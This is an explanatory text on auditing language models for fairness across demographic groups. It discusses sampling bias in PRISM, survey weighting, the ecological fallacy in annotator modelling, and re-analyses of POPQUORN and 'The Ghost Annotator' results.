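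PRISM's instructions to discuss values and controversies strongly affected what people talked about, so the raw gap is a poor estimate of the gap users experience in ordinary use. To estimate that, an auditor would have to reweight the topics using records of what each group normally asks.

### Giving every group the same prompts

Shared prompts, as in DICES-350 and part of Community Alignment, remove differences in topic. Prompts that more than one PRISM participant happened to write are a weaker substitute, because those participants chose the prompt themselves and may be unlike the rest of their groups.

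The choice of shared prompts still affects the result. If a developer's list contains mostly practical requests, an auditor using it would find only the 2-point gap in the example above and miss the larger gap on politics. The auditor can avoid this by asking members of both groups to write prompts, collecting the model's responses, and having members of both groups judge every response. The figures in the example would then produce these averages.

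| Who judges | Prompts that group A wrote | Prompts that group B wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75 | 65 |
| Group B | 72 | 60 |

Both groups are less satisfied with the responses to group B's prompts, by 10 and 12 points, so the model handles those prompts worse. On the same prompts, group B's members are 3 to 5 points less satisfied than group A's, a gap that differences in topic can't explain. The method works less well for personal requests, because raters may not know what the person who wrote the prompt needed. For these requests, the auditor also has to ask the people who wrote them how well the replies served them.

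## When samples and group labels misrepresent people

A gap between groups can hold only for the people in the study, even if it is large, precisely estimated and independent of topic. To claim that a model serves older people worse, an auditor needs older raters who resemble older people in general. Age also has to be related to what people like or dislike about the answers. If preferences differ mainly between people who trust chatbots and people who don't, an audit by age may miss the difference.

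### Who joins an online panel

PRISM could recruit only people who were registered with Prolific and fluent in English. Kirk and colleagues also describe the participants as active internet users who chose this particular task and worked for hourly pay. Survey researchers call it a coverage problem when a method can't reach some people at all, and self-selection when those it can reach choose whether to take part. In PRISM, 84% of participants had already used a language model, directly or inside another product. The sample may suit an audit of a chatbot's current users, but it is a poor basis for a claim about all adults because it contains few people who never saw a reason to try a language model.

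Self-selection can hide a real gap between groups. Suppose 80% of younger adults and 30% of older adults feel comfortable with chatbots. In both age groups, a model's answers satisfy 70% of the comfortable people and 40% of the others. Satisfaction is then 64% among younger adults and 49% among older ones. If only comfortable people sign up for the study, the auditor will measure 70% in both groups.

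Willingness to take part seems to vary with age. *PRISM-X* (2026) is a follow-up to PRISM with 530 people. It has 27% as many participants aged 18–24 as the original and 49% as many aged 55–64, though part of this difference could be due to participants moving up an age band. The follow-up sample still resembles the original overall, so it is also mostly young, highly educated and white. Agreement between two samples from the same source is therefore not evidence that either resembles the population.

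Matching a sample to the census helps, but recruiters can match only a few attributes. PRISM's American sample still overrepresented white people, even though Prolific had matched it on ethnicity and the researchers had rebalanced it afterwards. An auditor should therefore compare the people who finished a study with the census, even if the recruiter promised a representative sample.

A sample can also match the population on some attributes and misrepresent it on others. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) recruited Americans through Prolific and matched them to US adults on gender, age and political party. But 31% of the sample was Protestant, compared with 46% of the public, and 1% had no more than a middle-school education, compared with 10%. The sample was also whiter, less Hispanic and more optimistic about AI. That optimism is a particular problem for an audit of satisfaction because it could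 raise every model's ratings.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) point out in *Who and What?* that even if the whole sample matches the population, the few people who judge any one item may not. Suppose a group makes up 13% of the raters, and nine randomly chosen people judge each comment. About 29% of the comments, including some that insult the group, will then have no rater from it.

### What weighting can repair

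Survey weights correct for over- and under-representation by counting some people's answers more than others'. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters (5%) come from a group that makes up 15% of the population. Each of the 50 gets a weight of 15/5, or 3, and each of the other 950 gets 85/95, or about 0.895. If 40% of the group and 70% of everyone else are satisfied with a model, the unweighted result is 68.5% and the weighted result is 65.5%. The weighted result is correct for the population if the raters are typical of their groups.

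The correction makes the pooled result less precise, because it now depends more heavily on a few people. Statisticians describe the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{50 \times 3^2 + 950 \times 0.895^2} \approx 826$$

where $w_i$ is rater $i$'s weight. The formula is an approximation that works best when the weights are unrelated to the answers.

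Weighting doesn't change the group's own satisfaction estimate of 40%, because its members all have the same weight. The standard error is also still 6.9 points, because the sample includes only 50 of them. If the sample of 1,000 had matched the group's share of the population, it would have included 150 members, and the standard error would be 4 points. The effective sample size of 826 applies only to the pooled figure, and an auditor who quoted it beside the group's score would greatly overstate how much is known about the group.

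Larger imbalances reduce the effective sample size more when corrected. Correcting the education skew in *Chain of Alignment* would require a weight of 10 for people with no more than a middle-school education. In a sample of 1,000, the ten people in that group would then supply a tenth of the result, and the effective sample size would fall to about 550.

Weighting also assumes that the people who joined are typical of those in the same group who didn't. Suppose half of the under-represented group never goes online, and only 20% of that half would like the model's answers. The true figure for the group is then 30%, but the 50 online members still give 40%, and tripling their weight gives that wrong figure more influence without correcting it. An auditor could reduce self-selection bias by also weighting on experience with chatbots or attitudes to AI, provided a good population survey had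 asked the same questions. Weighting can't recover the answers of people the study could never have included, so the auditor has to recruit them by phone, in person or in another language.

### Whether a group label predicts a person's judgement

Better sampling can't help if the group labels are uninformative. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson warned against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from the average of their group. Even if women on average rate a comment as more toxic than men do, many women will still rate it as less toxic than the typical man does.

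*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much group labels help predict individuals' judgements. It used 111,780 judgements of whether online comments were toxic, made by 5,002 Americans who had each rated at least 20 comments. The researchers compared three models built on RoBERTa, a small language model. The baseline had a separate output layer for each rater, trained on that rater's own judgements. The second model added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group, such as people aged 25–34. The third was a control with the same extra layers but with raters shuffled among the groups, since a larger network might improve predictions by itself.

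The table gives average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and count mistakes on toxic and non-toxic comments equally.

| Raters | No groups | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary people | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |

None of the differences between models was statistically significant, and shuffled groups usually did slightly better than real ones. The result for non-binary people is hardly informative, because there were only 23 of them and their scores varied by several points between runs. Education and sexual orientation did not significantly improve the results either.

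However, all three models could learn from a rater's previous judgements. The experiment therefore tests whether a group label improves predictions when a model has a record of the rater's choices, but not whether it helps when there is no record. It also used one attribute at a time, so it could have missed an effect that exists only among, for example, older men with little education.

*Beyond Demographics*, a later study by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), covers both of these points. The researchers combined five sets of ratings, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, who judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text seemed. The safety ratings came from DICES-350. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both.

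For new texts rated by people who were in the training data, adding demographic attributes improved predictions on all five tasks. Adding each rater's identifying number instead improved them much more, and using both was hardly better than using the number alone. For raters who weren't in the training data, adding the attributes was almost no better than using the text alone.

The researchers traced the gains for familiar raters mainly to raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. If only one rater is a Latina woman aged 40–44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as precisely as an ID number would, and the model could learn her personal habits without learning anything about Latina women. A language model that stands in for a group could look accurate for the same reason, so the auditor has to test it on members of the group who didn't supply its training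 data.

### How averages can differ when prediction fails

Neither of these results shows that groups have the same average preferences. Suppose 60% of group A and 50% of group B call a chatbot's reply unsafe, and the groups are equally large. Without group labels, the best guess for everyone is "unsafe", which is right 55% of the time. With group labels, the best guess is right 60% of the time for group A and 50% for group B, still 55% overall. Group membership explains only about 1% of the variation in the ratings and doesn't improve the predictions. Yet if a million members of each group read the reply, 100,000 more people in group A than in group B will call it unsafe.

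Even when the groups' majorities disagree, with 55% of one group and 45% of the other preferring an answer, knowing someone's group raises the accuracy of predicting their preference only from 50% to 55%. An audit measures this difference between group averages, which a model trained to predict individuals can easily fail to use. The prediction studies matter more to a developer who wants to personalise answers, because tuning a separate model for each age group would do little for most users if people of the same age disagree with one another nearly as much as with everyone else.

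### When group effects depend on the raters in the sample

Other research has found clear differences between group averages. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people. They recruited them through Prolific in samples matched to the US population on sex, age and race. For one of the four tasks, 262 people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5. In a regression that accounted for some comments being more offensive than others and held raters' other attributes constant, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than Asian raters did, white raters 0.10 points lower and Hispanic raters 0.41 points lower. People aged 60–64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men's and women's ratings didn't differ significantly.

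This regression did not account for how strict each rater was, so it treated 50 ratings from one strict participant as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. When Maurer and colleagues refitted the model with a term for each rater, none of the group effects remained significant. The estimate for Black raters barely changed, from 0.183 to 0.187, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160. By the earlier formula for repeated ratings, the 13,036 ratings were equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones.

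The corrected 95% interval for the difference between Black and Asian raters runs from about −0.13 to 0.50 points on a five-point scale, so the data are compatible with no difference or with one of half a point. POPQUORN is therefore not proof that race affects offensiveness ratings, nor is the new analysis proof that it doesn't.

Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the comments' existing offensiveness scores, which came from an earlier set of raters. The correlation was 0.66 for white participants and about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. They suggest that most of the earlier raters were probably white. But each comment had more ratings from white participants, and averaging more ratings reduces noise. If each comment had six ratings from white participants and one from a Black participant, and 29% of the variation in ratings came from the comments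 themselves (about the level of agreement among the participants), a correlation of 0.66 for white participants would imply about 0.42 for Black participants, even if both groups judged comments the same way. A fair comparison would use the same number of white and Black ratings for each comment.

### Differences that appear only for some texts

A group's members may agree with everyone else about most texts and disagree strongly about a few. To look for such patterns, Maurer and colleagues analysed four datasets of harmful language. Their analysis included up to 19 rater characteristics, more than 300 text features and combinations of these, plus a separate term for each rater and each text. Their method pulls small or uncertain effects strongly towards zero, and they counted an effect only if its 90% interval excluded zero.

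In POPQUORN, seven effects passed this test. Five were features of the text, such as the number of words with negative sentiment, and two combined a text feature with a characteristic of the rater. No rater characteristic passed on its own. For example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In a dataset about hate speech, the effect of age depended on politics. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. An audit by age alone would average these opposite patterns and might find no effect of age.

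The researchers also randomly split the raters in a third dataset into two demographically similar halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. For example, raters in Egypt responded differently to abusive words in only one half. A promising combination therefore needs to be tested on new raters.

In the fourth dataset, attitudes seemed to affect ratings more than demographics did. The most consistent effects came from whether a rater thought a particular comment was fine to see and whether they thought it should be removed. But these questions are so close to asking whether the comment is toxic that they do little to explain why people disagree. More general attitudes, such as how much someone cares about protecting vulnerable people, are less similar to the rating itself and may be more useful in an audit. Concern for vulnerable people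 was the only rater characteristic with an effect by itself in both halves of the dataset that the researchers had split.

### How broad a group should be

Auditors often merge small groups to get enough data, but the merged group's name can mislead. In PRISM's regional analysis, 94% of the people in the "Middle East" category are from Israel, so a high score for that category is mainly a result about Israelis and may not apply to Egyptians or Iraqis. Everyone in the group for Northern America outside the US is Canadian. The "Other" ethnic category includes both Indigenous people and people who describe themselves as Middle Eastern or Arab, and Kirk and colleagues point out that such a category has little real meaning.

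A broad category can also hide a loss. Suppose an auditor tests a reward model on a category of 120 people from three communities.

| Community | Raters | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 70% |
| Second | 40 | 68% |
| Third | 10 | 60% |
| Whole category | 120 | 68.5% |

The category appears well served if we look only at the 69% accuracy for all raters in the study, but the model is much less accurate for the third community. Reporting the communities separately reveals this difference but doesn't show whether the loss is real. With 20 comparisons per rater and the modest within-rater correlation assumed earlier, the 95% interval for the gap between the third community and the other two runs from about −1 to 19 points. The auditor can report a possible loss and recruit more members of that community.

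Combining attributes leaves even fewer raters in each group. The categories in the POPQUORN regression allow 360 combinations of gender, race, age and education, but only 262 people rated offensiveness. At least 98 combinations therefore have no rater, and many others probably have just one.

Some people don't fit the categories. PRISM let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into groups. Maurer and colleagues merged the rarer multiracial identities into one category and excluded people who gave more than one religion or sexuality, about 2% of the raters in the hate-speech dataset. Such decisions are often statistically necessary, but they can remove the people an audit is meant to find. An audit report should list the original answers in each category, with how many people gave each one, and explain who was left out.

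The best categories are relevant to how the model is used. For a health chatbot, access to a doctor may matter more than ethnicity. For a filter that removes insults, the auditor needs people from the groups that the insults target. Kirk and colleagues also suggest grouping people by their preferences or their descriptions of themselves, which could reveal a division that no demographic question captures. The auditor then has to define the groups with one set of comparisons and measure their losses with another, as when picking out the lowest-scoring group.

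### A large group of raters with a poor match

A group's size in a dataset doesn't show how well a model matches that group's judgements. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) with people who had rated how offensive online comments were. They focused on the ten largest groups defined by age, gender and region of origin. The largest was 169 men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

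For each rating, the researchers scored the mismatch between the model's prediction and the person's label. They summarised each rater by the three quartiles of these scores. They profiled each model the same way, but used only its "ghost predictions", where it chose a label that no human rater had chosen. They then identified the quarter of raters whose quartiles were most similar to the model's and counted how many members of each group were in it. If similarity were unrelated to demographics, about 25% of each group would be in that quarter.

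When the researchers built the models' profiles from three other datasets, only 21–22% of the young sub-Saharan African men were in the nearest quarter, the lowest share of the ten groups. The highest share, 28–29%, was among women aged 30–50 from Oceania. The results were nearly identical for all four models. Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more raters from a group isn't enough to align a model with it, and they suspect the cause is a bias in the text all the models were first trained on.

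The evidence for this is weak. With 169 people, a share of 25% has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the observed share is only about one standard error below 25%. The lowest of ten groups would usually be further below 25% than that even if the groups did not differ. Agreement between the four models adds little evidence, because the same 169 people appear in every comparison. The result also changed when the profiles came from the same dataset as the raters. The group's share was then 13% for the smaller Llama model and 27% for the larger one, and it was the lowest of the ten groups for only two of the four models.

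The similarity measure is also hard to interpret because it compares the relative sizes of the three quartiles and ignores their overall level. A rater whose mismatch scores are all twice as high as another's would count as equally similar to the model. The measure therefore doesn't capture how often the model and the rater choose the same label. Reporting that rate for each group would make the results clearer.

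The study also doesn't test the effect of recruiting more raters. The researchers used finished models and didn't train them on these ratings, so the number of sub-Saharan African men in the dataset could not have improved how well the models agree with them. To test this, researchers would have to tune copies of one model on ratings from different numbers of these men, then measure how well each copy agrees with other men in the group.
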